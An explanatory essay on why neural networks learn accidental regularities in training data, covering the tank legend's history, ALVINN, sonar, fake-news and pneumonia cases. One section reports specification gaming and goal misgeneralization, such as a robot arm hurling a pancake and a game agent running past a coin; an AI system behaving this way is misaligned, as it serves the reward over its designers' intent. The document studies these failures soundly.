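# Why neural networks learn the regularities of their training data rather than the intended concept: the lesson of the 1980s and its later history

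## What does it mean to learn the data instead of the concept?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "mug", through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by, which are called weights. The designers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run the procedure, which adjusts the weights until the outputs match the answers. The resulting rule works on those examples, but it may not be the intended concept, which is the rule the designers want the network to apply to new inputs as well.

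Neural networks often learn whatever pattern in the training data predicts the answer, including patterns that are there only by accident, instead of the intended concept. "The lesson of the 1980s" is a loose name for this problem, and no single theorem or paper stands behind it. People put the summary together afterwards from inspections of small early networks, a logical argument that any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, and a much-repeated story about an army network that recognised the weather instead of tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this probably never happened. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists five names for the problem, including "dataset bias" and "covariate shift". Animals can do the same thing, and the paper repeats an anecdote about laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart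 in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, but were smelling the paint.

### How training works

A photograph reaches the network as a list of numbers. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, makes 30,000 of them. The right answer, called the label, is also a number: say 1 for a mug and 0 for a bowl. Suppose the network outputs 0.70 for a photo of a mug. It is off by 0.30, and a common way to score the mistake is to square it, which gives an error of 0.09. The training procedure then works out, for every weight, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower that error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that helps. After one round the output might be 0.71 and the error 0.0841. Thousands of rounds over all the photos bring the average error close to zero. In symbols:

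E(w) = average over the training examples of (f(x, w) − y)²

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here x is the list of numbers for one photo, y its label, w the weights, f the network's whole calculation and η a small step size. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a procedure of this kind for networks with "hidden" units between input and output, and reported that these units came to capture "the regularities in the task". A regularity, in this sense, is any pattern in the training data that helps to predict the label. However, the network receives only examples of the task.

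The two formulas contain the examples and their labels, the encoding (how someone turned photos into numbers), the architecture (the form of the calculation f) and the error measure. The only other terms are technical settings such as the step size and the starting weights. No term stands for what the designers meant by "mug", so their intention can only enter through the examples, the encoding, the architecture or the error measure. As Bell and Wang (2024) write in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, developers usually know what they want the function to do but can rarely specify how it should do it, and they have limited control over which of the many functions that fit the data they will get.

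### Mugs, bowls and two tables

Suppose a shop wants a program that tells mugs from bowls. An assistant photographs 200 mugs on a wooden table and 200 bowls on a white one. The designers train the program on half the photos of each and keep the rest for a held-out test, which is a test on examples collected with the training data but left out of training. A colleague later takes 100 new photos of mugs and 100 of bowls, with half of each kind on the wooden table and half on the white one.

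The first of three learners is a lookup table, which stores every training photo with its label and picks a label at random for any other photo. The second is a table-colour rule, which answers "mug" when the table is wooden and "bowl" when it is white. The third is a shape rule, which uses the object's shape.

| Learner | Training photos | Held-out photos, same session | New photos, table and object independent |
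|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Table-colour rule | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Shape rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lookup table memorises individual examples and has no rule that applies to new ones, so it fails the held-out test. The table-colour rule does apply to new photos from the same session, so it gets a perfect score on that test. This rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on an artefact and works only where the artefact is present. An artefact is a regularity that exists only because of how people collected, encoded, ordered or labelled the data.

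Holding back more photos would not help. The table-colour rule and the shape rule give identical answers on all 400 photos from the first session, so no score on those photos can distinguish them. Training cannot distinguish them either, because both rules have zero error, and at zero error the update formula changes nothing. Their answers differ only under a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. The two scores of 50 per cent in the last column also come from different failures. The lookup table is right about half the time on every sort of photo. The table-colour rule is right about every mug on wood and wrong about every mug on white, so a customer with a white table would be much worse off with it than with the lookup table.

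In a real experiment of this kind, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, because the moons were smaller. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have used the location shortcut. So the choice of architecture can build in part of the designer's intention that the examples leave out.

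Memorisation also happens in practice. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. A network called Inception still learned to match every training label, but it scored 9.78 per cent on test images, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels and the same settings, it again scored 100 per cent in training, but 85.75 per cent on the test. A network can therefore score perfectly in training without learning anything useful, which is why researchers also test networks on data held out from training.

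Real networks that memorise differ somewhat from lookup tables. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained twenty small networks on the same random labels from different starting weights. The networks agreed on the training images but contradicted one another on unseen ones, with growing confidence. If each network simply gave an image the label of the most similar stored image, by a shared measure of similarity, they would have agreed on the unseen images too. The networks also needed fewer presentations of each image when the training set was larger. This is odd because one random label carries no information about another, so storing each image separately should take the same number of presentations whatever the size of the set. Attri and Guth do not have a mechanism for this, and their networks were small. The difference from a lookup table matters little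 for the comparison with shortcuts, because in both cases nothing useful carries over to new photos.

### Where accidental assumptions get in

The shop's training data contained a hidden assumption that mugs belong on wood, though nobody there had decided this. A hidden assumption is something true of every training example that nobody stated and that may be false elsewhere. Such assumptions can be very simple. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as j + o − 6 and asks the user for the unknown values. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns, so the computer always asked a question before it answered. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?"

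The choice of examples caused the same problem in a larger case, a corpus of about 45,000 news articles that researchers use to train fake-news detectors, often with reported accuracy above 98 per cent. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited the corpus and found that every genuine article came from the newswire Reuters, while the fake ones came from other outlets. The agency's name appears in 99.2 per cent of the genuine articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones, so a program can sort the corpus very well by checking for that name, without assessing whether an article is true.

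Duplicate examples and the order in which examples are collected can do similar damage. The corpus contained 6,251 duplicates, and unless the designers remove them, about a fifth of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set. The held-out test then can't reliably detect even memorisation, the one fault it is normally good at detecting. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes an account by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box and therefore one class at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, and the classifier learned to recognise the bubbles. Dietterich advised always randomising, even without knowing what one is controlling for.

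Encoding is easier to overlook because it feels like clerical work. Each article in the news corpus has a subject field, which takes one of two values for genuine articles and one of six others for fake ones. If the designers include that field in the input, a network can tell genuine articles from fake ones without using the text. Verma trained a classifier on the subject field alone, and it made no mistakes.

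Finally, the labels can differ from the intended concept. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool that Amazon developed to pick strong candidates from their résumés. Its labels came from past human decisions, so they recorded whom earlier recruiters had preferred, not who would do the job well. The tool favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not fix this, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

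Cleaning a dataset after it has been collected has limits. When Verma removed the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates from the news corpus, the score of a simple word-counting classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981 (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect). House style remained, spread over thousands of words. When tested on LIAR, a separate collection of political claims rated by fact-checkers, the classifier ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. This result probably overstates the problem a little, since LIAR consists of short claims and the training corpus of whole articles, and almost any text classifier would do worse after such a change. But the scores within the corpus clearly did not measure an ability to detect falsehood.

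### Real predictors and wrong objectives

Some unwanted regularities are not artefacts. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other, but such a correlation can still be dependable. Bell and Wang's example is tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both, so the brightness of the night helps to predict the tide and will continue to do so. In their survey of the machine-learning literature, they found researchers using "spurious" in four other senses, for correlations that are irrelevant to the task, that fail on new data, that a human would not use, or that do social harm. A correlation can easily be spurious in one of these senses but not in another.

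Dermatologists tend to hold a ruler against a skin lesion only when it worries them, so a ruler in a clinical photo predicts malignancy, and according to press coverage one image classifier picked up on this. The cue works in the clinic as well as in the data, as long as dermatologists keep measuring this way. But the program is supposed to give the doctor a second opinion, and if it relies on the ruler, it only repeats the doctor's own suspicion. Gender in the hiring records is a similar case, since it really did predict what the recruiters had done. New photos with the tables swapped will make the mug shortcut fail, but in more photos from the same clinics the ruler will still predict malignancy.

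A badly chosen objective is a different fault. In one simulation, a designer rewarded a robot arm for every moment that a pancake was not on the floor, and the arm learned to hurl the pancake into the air as hard as it could. The arm learned to do what was rewarded, but the reward was badly chosen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, which was exactly what its designers wanted. It learned to run to the end of the level instead, because that reliably led to the coin during training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the first kind of failure specification gaming, where the specification is incorrect, and the second goal misgeneralization, where more than one goal fits the training data. A practical way to tell them apart is to keep measuring the designers' own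 score under new conditions. The arm continues to score well, while the agent's score drops once the coin is moved. Both faults can also occur in one system.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a wrong objective is more dangerous than biased data, because a better algorithm pursues a wrong objective more effectively and representative data can't correct it. By contrast, when a system fails because of biased data, its failures provide the counterexamples needed for its next round of training. This argument is good for systems that keep learning from their mistakes but weaker for those that don't, and it seems to assume that shortcut failures are clumsy and easy to spot. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while an expert bot showed the way. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order,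 the agent followed it just as skilfully and incurred repeated penalties, even though its input included the running score. It did worse than an agent that stood still, which would have ended near zero.

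## Did an army network really learn the weather instead of tanks?

People usually illustrate the problem with a story about tanks. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network that could find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained a network on half of each set. It classified all the remaining photos correctly. They delivered it to the Pentagon, which found in its own tests that the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

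The tank story explains the problem very well, because the weather plays the same role as the table colour did with the mugs and bowls. It is much less reliable as history. Yudkowsky warned that he had never found an original source, and later searchers have not found one either.

### How the versions conflict

The writer Gwern collected about twenty versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they differ in almost every detail. Some are set in the early days of neural networks, others in the 1980s or during the Gulf War of 1991. The researchers usually work for the US military, but in a 2007 statistics textbook they work for NATO. In some versions the network has to find hidden tanks, while in others it has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. The number of photos ranges from 100 to thousands.

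The feature that distinguishes the two sets of photos also varies between versions of the story. Clouds are the most common, but in one introduction to AI the photographer shoots the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, so the shadows fall at different angles. In another version, somebody developed two rolls of film differently. The earliest printed versions put the tanks in sunshine, while Yudkowsky's puts them under cloud. Depending on the version, the researchers discover the fault within hours, after taking new photos, or during a failed demonstration for military officers. A university lecture from 2002 describes robot tanks that do nothing on sunny days and fire wildly on hazy ones.

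Some versions of the story also get the lesson wrong. In these, the network fails on the first photos it sees outside the training set. If those photos were taken on the same days as the training photos, the failure suggests that the network memorised its training set rather than learned a shortcut.

These contradictions suggest that the tellers were not working from a common document. They don't prove that somebody made the story up, because true stories also change as people retell them.

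### The trail back to 1991

The earliest known printed version of the story is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research, and his brother Stuart. They introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the neural-network approach to AI). They set it in the early days of the perceptron, a trainable network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, but named no source. They used the story to argue that a network must resemble a human brain to generalise as people do.

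Hubert Dreyfus used nearly the same words in a book of the same year but left out "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). The book also adds that the army returned "on a later day" to photograph the tanks. Anyone who read only the book would take the story for a fact.

The 1972 edition of that book does not contain the story. A similar story appears in a November 1991 episode of the television series *The Machine That Changed the World*, so Dreyfus had probably been telling it for a while before he printed it. In 1994 a review of methods in chemistry credited the story to a different programme, the BBC's *Horizon*. The same year, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira passed it on to an online forum and asked whether it had really happened.

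Many retellings set the events in the 1980s, but nobody has produced a document from that decade, only later memories of it. Chris Brew wrote in 2017 that he had heard the story in 1984, with pigeons in place of neural networks. If he remembered the date correctly, the story was circulating years before the Dreyfuses printed it. A Reddit user recalled in 2015 that the US Army had tested image-recognition seekers for missiles in northern Germany, where they did very well because they were reacting to features of the trees. Other vehicles in the same forests also triggered the seekers, while tanks in the desert did not. This account is fairly specific and quite believable, but it is an anonymous memory from about thirty years later, and it involves trees rather than weather.

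Kaufman thought somebody had probably invented the story to make a point. Even the early tellers called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, the story lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts, and nobody involved had ever come forward to correct it. He had also assumed that such a project could only have taken place in the five to ten years before 1992, but he withdrew that assumption in 2017 after a commenter pointed him to a tank-recognition project from the early 1960s.

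### Philco's classifier and Fredkin's question

*Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) described this project, which the two carried out at the electronics company Philco in Pennsylvania. Their program looked for targets in aerial photographs. A set of small classifiers each made a decision about a local patch of the photo, and a second level combined those decisions. Laveen Kanal recalled in 1991 that the team had calculated the weights by statistical methods instead of adjusting them round by round, so this was not quite a neural network in the later sense. He also recalled that the program recognised tanks well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The team couldn't publish them, and the agency diverted the promised funding to a rival optical technique.

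Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure, according to Gwern. The method would also have made the simplest version of the story difficult. Before classification, the team ran the photos through an operation called a Laplacian, which responds to differences between neighbouring pixels. A common form of it replaces each pixel's brightness p with

4p − (sum of the brightness of its four neighbours)

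Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and its four neighbours have 90 each. The result is 400 − 360 = 40. If the whole photo is brighter by 50, the result is 600 − 560, still 40. The result is always zero in an area of even brightness, so mostly edges remain. The Philco team noted in its 1962 report that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

However, shadows also have edges, so a classifier that received only edges could still use shadows to tell a sunny wood from a cloudy one, as in the Dreyfuses' version. Gwern partly answers this by noting that the Philco photos seem to have been taken in similar and perhaps controlled lighting. He also found no mention of any later test on independent photos. That makes the story's discovery scene unlikely, but it also means that a hidden fault could have gone unnoticed. His conclusion that this project could not have had the problem is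 therefore a little too strong, although nothing suggests that it did.

The other lead is a recollection by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had founded an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. In February 2013 he wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. He recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on training "a random net" to detect tanks. At the end, he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

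Fredkin could see for himself from the audience that the pictures differed in brightness, but he only guessed that the network relied on this difference, and he didn't write that anyone had ever checked. It is also uncertain whose talk he heard. "A random net" sounds more like one of Rosenblatt's perceptrons, many of which had randomly wired connections, than like Philco's statistically designed classifier.

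### Could the record still be secret?

The lack of a published report on an Army network doesn't prove very much. Gwern argues that if some other Army project were the real origin of the story, it would have left reports, and the government would have declassified them by now. But a CIA programme stayed out of the literature for more than fifty years. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) was the first publication to show, from declassified files, that the CIA's centre for interpreting aerial photographs had studied Rosenblatt's perceptron from 1963 to 1966. A contract document of January 1966 also lists four other recognition systems, built for the Army and the Air Force, and reports serious deficiencies in all of them.

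*Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) describes a machine with adjustable weights that had to tell tanks from terrain and other backgrounds. The CIA released the report in 2005 with the contractor's name blacked out. The machine correctly identified 88.9 per cent of the tanks and 61.4 per cent of the backgrounds, or 84.3 per cent overall. Those figures imply that about five in six of the test pictures showed tanks, so a machine that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83 per cent. The engineers suspected that they had over-trained their machine by continuing until it made no errors even on poor examples. Their discussion of the results does not mention weather or brightness. The scores are far below the perfect ones in the legend, although one would expect a perfect score from a network that had found an easy artefact.

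### How a question may have become a fact

Gwern has proposed a route from Fredkin's remark to the finished story. The evidence for it is uneven:

| Proposed step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The Philco team presented its tank recogniser, and Fredkin was in the audience | The project is real. That Fredkin heard this team and not another is conjecture |
| Fredkin asked whether the network had only learned brightness | His own recollection, about fifty years later |
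| The speakers could not settle the question on the spot | Conjecture |
| Listeners repeated the objection until it became a report of a real failure | Conjecture |
| Nobody corrected the rumour, because the Army had classified the work | Kanal recalled the secrecy. Its effect on the rumour is conjecture |
| Tellers invented the missing details, such as how the fault came to light | Later versions do differ in this way. There is no record of the process before 1991 |
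| Dreyfus put the story into print and later writers followed him | He did print it. But many later versions contradict his on basic details |

The fourth step is the most important, and it has a documented parallel. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, which told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice the flaw. By June 2017 a blogger was describing it as a network that had gone wrong by accident. If a published experiment that anyone could look up was misreported within about a year, a remark at the end of a talk could easily have been misreported in the same way over thirty years.

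A small detail also supports a link with the Philco project. In 2017, Tom White recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had told a version of the tank story in classes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about twenty years earlier, and had apparently said the results were classified. That agrees with Kanal's account, but most stories about secret military research would include such a detail.

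### The case that something like it happened

Minsky is the most prominent person to have told the story as fact. In a recorded interview from 2011, he described a perceptron at an American research institution that perfectly separated forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from those without. A few hours later, its makers discovered that they had developed the two rolls of film differently, and that the machine was just measuring the total amount of light. He did not say which institution, who was involved or when it happened. Minsky was a long-standing critic of perceptrons, as Dreyfus was of AI in general, so the story suited both men, who perhaps had little reason to check it.

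The mechanism he described is plausible. A perceptron bases its decisions on weighted sums of light readings, and if the weights are all equal, the sum measures the picture's overall brightness. Rosenblatt's own machine, the Mark I Perceptron, had a grid of only 20 by 20 light sensors. A tank half hidden by trees would be very hard to make out on that grid, while a difference in overall brightness would affect all 400 readings. Gwern, who considers the danger exaggerated, also accepts that something roughly like the story could have happened. Some early network probably did make this mistake, but nobody has identified a particular army network that did.

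Two other cases have better evidence because the people who reported them were directly involved. In the same interview, Minsky said that a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish the sheet music of Bach chorales from that of chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that one set had single whole notes in a bottom corner, where the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked the data and told him he had guessed right.

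Minsky found the pattern himself, and the person who ran the experiment confirmed it, so this story is much stronger evidence than his tank story. But it is still a single memory of an undated event, and Minsky didn't explain how his friend established that the perceptron was using the corner, rather than just that the corner would have been enough. The notes in the corner may also not have been an artefact. If the corner held the end of the piece, the perceptron may have learned a real difference in how Bach and the students finished their chorales, though almost certainly not the one its maker intended.

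Thomas Dietterich's insect photographs, in which the classifier recognised the bubbles in the alcohol, are better evidence still. He was describing his own project and admitting an embarrassing mistake, which people seldom invent. He could also explain how the artefact got into the data. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the network's answer, showed him that the classifier was ignoring the insects. However, his account is only a short informal comment, without accuracy figures or a test on photos free of bubbles. Dietterich evidently knew the tank story when he wrote it, because he said he had made "the oldest mistake in the book", even if the story was apocryphal.

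## What did early networks for sonar, driving and medicine pick up?

Published experiments from the late 1980s and the 1990s are better evidence than the tank story, because they come with designs and numbers. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to distinguish sonar echoes of a metal cylinder, which stood in for a naval mine, from echoes of a rock of roughly the same shape. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description that accompanies the public copy of their data, lists 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from rock. Gorman and Sejnowski reduced each echo to 60 numbers, which record how much energy came back in different frequency bands, and varied the network's middle layer from no hidden units to 24.

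An object can sound quite different from the side than from the end, and the echoes came from many angles. Gorman and Sejnowski first divided all 208 echoes at random into 13 groups of 16. They trained on twelve groups and tested on the other, repeating this until every group had been tested. Scores varied between groups, presumably because some contained echoes from angles that were scarce in training. The researchers then divided the echoes into two halves of 104, one for training and one for testing, and tried to split the echoes from each angle evenly between them.

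| Hidden units | Test accuracy, random splits | Test accuracy, balanced split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| 6 | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| 12 | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 84.5% | 89.2% |

With 12 hidden units, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, even though the network trained on only 104 echoes instead of 192. More examples usually help, so covering the angles seems to have mattered more than the number of echoes. This suggests that the network had learned how the two materials sound from particular directions, rather than a rule for metal that works from any direction. Balancing the split raised the score by making the test more like the training set, so the higher figure applies only if a ship meets mines from angles that the training set covers.

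However, the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The data did not include detailed angles, so Gorman and Sejnowski sorted the echoes into clusters of similar ones and divided each cluster between the two halves. Many test echoes therefore closely resembled a training echo, which would help even a learner that only compared echoes. There was also only one balanced split, and a gap of 5.7 points on 104 echoes amounts to about six echoes. Chance could also explain some of the variation among the random splits, since a single echo in a group of 16 changes the score by more than six points. The angles alone also don't explain why the network without hidden units did worse on the balanced split.

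Neither kind of split could show whether the network would recognise a different cylinder, because the training and test echoes came from the same cylinder. Three trained listeners classified between 88 and 97 per cent of the signals correctly, but they may have used information in the raw sound that was missing from the 60 numbers.

### Learning to steer from a good driver

The sonar researchers could only rearrange the echoes they had, but Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, could change the images his network received. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. He first described it in *ALVINN* in 1989, after training it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. It drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus. Pomerleau considered it an advantage that "the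 data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features".

The hidden units learned to detect different features depending on the artificial pictures used for training. When all the roads had the same width, the units responded to whole roads in certain positions, but when the widths varied, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of the road. The constant width was an unstated assumption in the data, and the network's method of steering depended on it.

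Pomerleau also foresaw and blocked one shortcut. One of the network's inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of its outputs had to indicate the same for the current image. The two values almost always match, so the network could have copied the input to the output without using the image. He therefore set the input at random early in training and supplied the true value only once the network had learned to determine the output from the image.

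Artificial road pictures took about six hours to generate and differed from real roads in important ways. A network trained on gently curved roads had trouble with a sharp bend. In 1991, Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* replaced the artificial pictures with live images from the van's camera while a person drove, using the person's steering direction as the label.

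However, a good driver provides poor training examples. The driver stays in the middle of the road, so the examples never show how to steer back when the van has drifted towards the edge. When the network drives, its small errors soon take the van into those positions. A long straight stretch also produces hundreds of nearly identical images labelled "straight ahead", and training on them can overwrite what the network has learned about bends.

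Pomerleau made 14 altered copies of every camera image to supply the missing examples of recovery. In the later version, software shifted the view by up to 0.6 metres to either side and rotated it by up to 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to be off course. It also recalculated the steering label for each copy. If the van appeared too far to the left, for instance, the label became a turn further to the right than the driver had made.

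To stop straight stretches from crowding out bends, he kept a buffer of 200 past examples and trained on all of them in each round, replacing fifteen old examples with new ones each time. Discarding the oldest would fill the buffer with right turns during a long right-hand bend. He then tried discarding the examples on which the network made the smallest errors, since it had already learned those. But if the driver's attention lapsed for a moment, the mistaken example stayed in the buffer until the network learned to copy the mistake, so he had to discard some examples at random as well. He finally chose replacements that kept the average steering direction in the buffer as close as possible to straight ahead.

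In *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) compared these methods on a 100-metre section of bicycle path. He had trained the networks on a different section, which ended in a long right turn.

| Training | Average position on the path | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Live images only | Drove off the right-hand side | – |
| Live images plus altered copies | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
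| Altered copies and buffer | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

The network trained only on live images had learned to turn right. The test was short, but all the networks processed the same number of images in training, so the difference between them came from the choice of images. Both remedies depended on knowledge that was not in the images. Making the altered copies required a model of the camera and of how people steer, and the buffer rule relied on left and right turns balancing out in the long run.

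### The grass beside the road

A more persistent problem arose when Pomerleau trained a network on about two miles of a four-lane highway with a grassy median. The median appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The triangle was larger the further left the van was, so its size was a good guide to how sharply to steer. The network weighted it heavily while largely ignoring the centre and bottom of the image.

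He tested the network on 180 images, 32 of which had a guardrail in place of the grass. Its steering error more than doubled on those 32. On the road it also swerved slightly towards or away from other vehicles, depending on how bright they were against the background. After about four miles it reached a bridge, where a concrete barrier replaced the grass, and swerved so badly that the safety driver had to take over.

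To make the networks depend less on unreliable cues such as grass, Pomerleau added random noise to every pixel during training. This had worked well for other researchers on a different task, but here it made the steering worse at every noise level he tried. The noise hid thin, reliable cues such as lane markings but left large patches of grass visible, so the networks relied on the grass even more.

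Guardrails and passing cars are solid shapes, so Pomerleau added solid shapes instead and called them "structured noise". Three out of every four times it presented a training image, the software picked a starting point, usually near one of the upper corners. If the point lay within a distinct patch of about the right size, such as the grass, it changed the brightness of the whole patch. Otherwise it grew a new patch there and gave it a single random brightness.

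The shape of a new patch came partly from the network itself. The software chose one hidden unit, h, at random and looked at the weights that connected it to the pixels. Starting from pixel s, it added pixel i to the patch if

α · |wᵢₕ − wₛₕ| + (1 − α) · (distance from i to s) < T

Here wᵢₕ is the weight from pixel i to the hidden unit, T is a fixed limit, and α is a number between 0.1 and 0.3, chosen anew for each image. The distance term keeps the patch compact. The weight term makes it follow the lines the hidden unit was already sensitive to, which on a road mostly run towards the horizon. As a result, the patches looked fairly realistic and disturbed the network as much as patches of their size could. The correct steering direction stayed the same whatever the software drew, so a network that relied on the corners of the image would keep making errors.

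The method reduced the network's error on the guardrail images to about the same level as on the whole test set. The network's weights on the upper corners shrank, and it relied mainly on the painted line at the left edge of the lane. On the highway where the other network had failed after four miles, its best run was 21.2 miles and crossed the same bridge. Comparing a best run with a single failure slightly overstates the method's benefit, though the four-mile run had also been lucky, with little traffic and no guardrails.

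This was an early attempt to control which features a network relies on, but Pomerleau had to specify in advance how large irrelevant objects are, where they tend to appear, that they have roughly even brightness and that they do not affect the correct steering. These are facts about roads, and he would have needed a different set for another task. The programmer was again deciding which features mattered, although by altering the examples instead of writing a detector. Pomerleau (1993) acknowledged this in his title, *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving*.

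The method also handled only the distractions it modelled. The 21.2-mile run ended because the road's width changed, which the structured noise had not simulated.

Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have been a simpler solution, partly because nobody would want a cruise control that took hours to train. His better argument was that the grass is a good guide over many miles of highway and fails only in rare places such as bridges. A longer drive would include a few bridges, but far more examples in which relying on the grass was correct. In the mug example, by contrast, more photos taken elsewhere would quickly have exposed the reliance on the wooden table.

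### Why asthma looked protective

In medicine, the misleading pattern can hold at every hospital in the data. In the 1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (Cooper et al., 1997) compared several methods on about 14,000 patients' records.

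Caruana and colleagues (2015) later reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset a network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors. The score is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. On another dataset the network's lead was only about 0.02.

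The project also tested a program that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 in 100 patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, but they get intensive care and only 6 in 100 die. Among all other patients, 10 in 100 die. The records contain only the death rates of 6 and 10 in 100, so any accurate model will rate asthma as a sign of low risk. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma will lose the intensive care that kept their death rate low, and 20 or more in 100 will die.

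The network was meant to learn how much danger a patient was in before doctors chose a treatment, but the labels recorded who died after treatment. A held-out test on the same records could not have revealed the difference, and the asthma pattern would have stopped holding only once doctors began to act on the predictions.

The project's members decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma rule from the data, a more accurate network must have done so too. This is very likely, but nobody had looked inside a network and found the rule there. Their main worry was that the network might contain similar patterns that nobody had thought to look for, since they could have handled asthma by removing it from the inputs or correcting the labels for those patients. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for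 example, might also receive especially intensive care and so appear to be at low risk.

That worry was reasonable, because asthma again appeared to lower the risk when Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a model that graphs the effect of each factor. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which doctors also tend to treat urgently. The model was about as accurate as the less readable methods they compared it with. Giving up the network in the 1990s had meant losing some accuracy, but by 2015 a readable model involved less of a sacrifice, at least for records with a few dozen well-defined entries per patient.

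### St George's was not a neural network

A program at St George's medical school in London often appears in lists of neural networks that learned the wrong thing, but it was not a neural network. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 blog post by Alexander Harrowell, which follows the tank story with this case. Harrowell calls the program a neural network, places it at the medical school of St Thomas' Hospital, and claims it learned that successful students were usually white.

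Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program by hand to do the first screening of applicants. He studied how the school's selectors chose applicants and adjusted his rules until, by 1982, the program agreed with them in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the law against racial discrimination, found that the program marked down women and people with non-European names. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview for this reason.

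Like Amazon's hiring tool, the St George's case shows the danger of treating past decisions as correct, since close agreement with biased selectors looked like success. But it doesn't show what a training procedure would learn from examples on its own, because a person chose the factors and their weights.

The St George's case also shows that people don't always catch a bad rule they can read. In the pneumonia project, they caught the asthma rule because they could read it. The rules at St George's were readable too, but the school used them for several years, until two of its own doctors complained to the Commission.

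## Why can examples alone not fix the intended concept?

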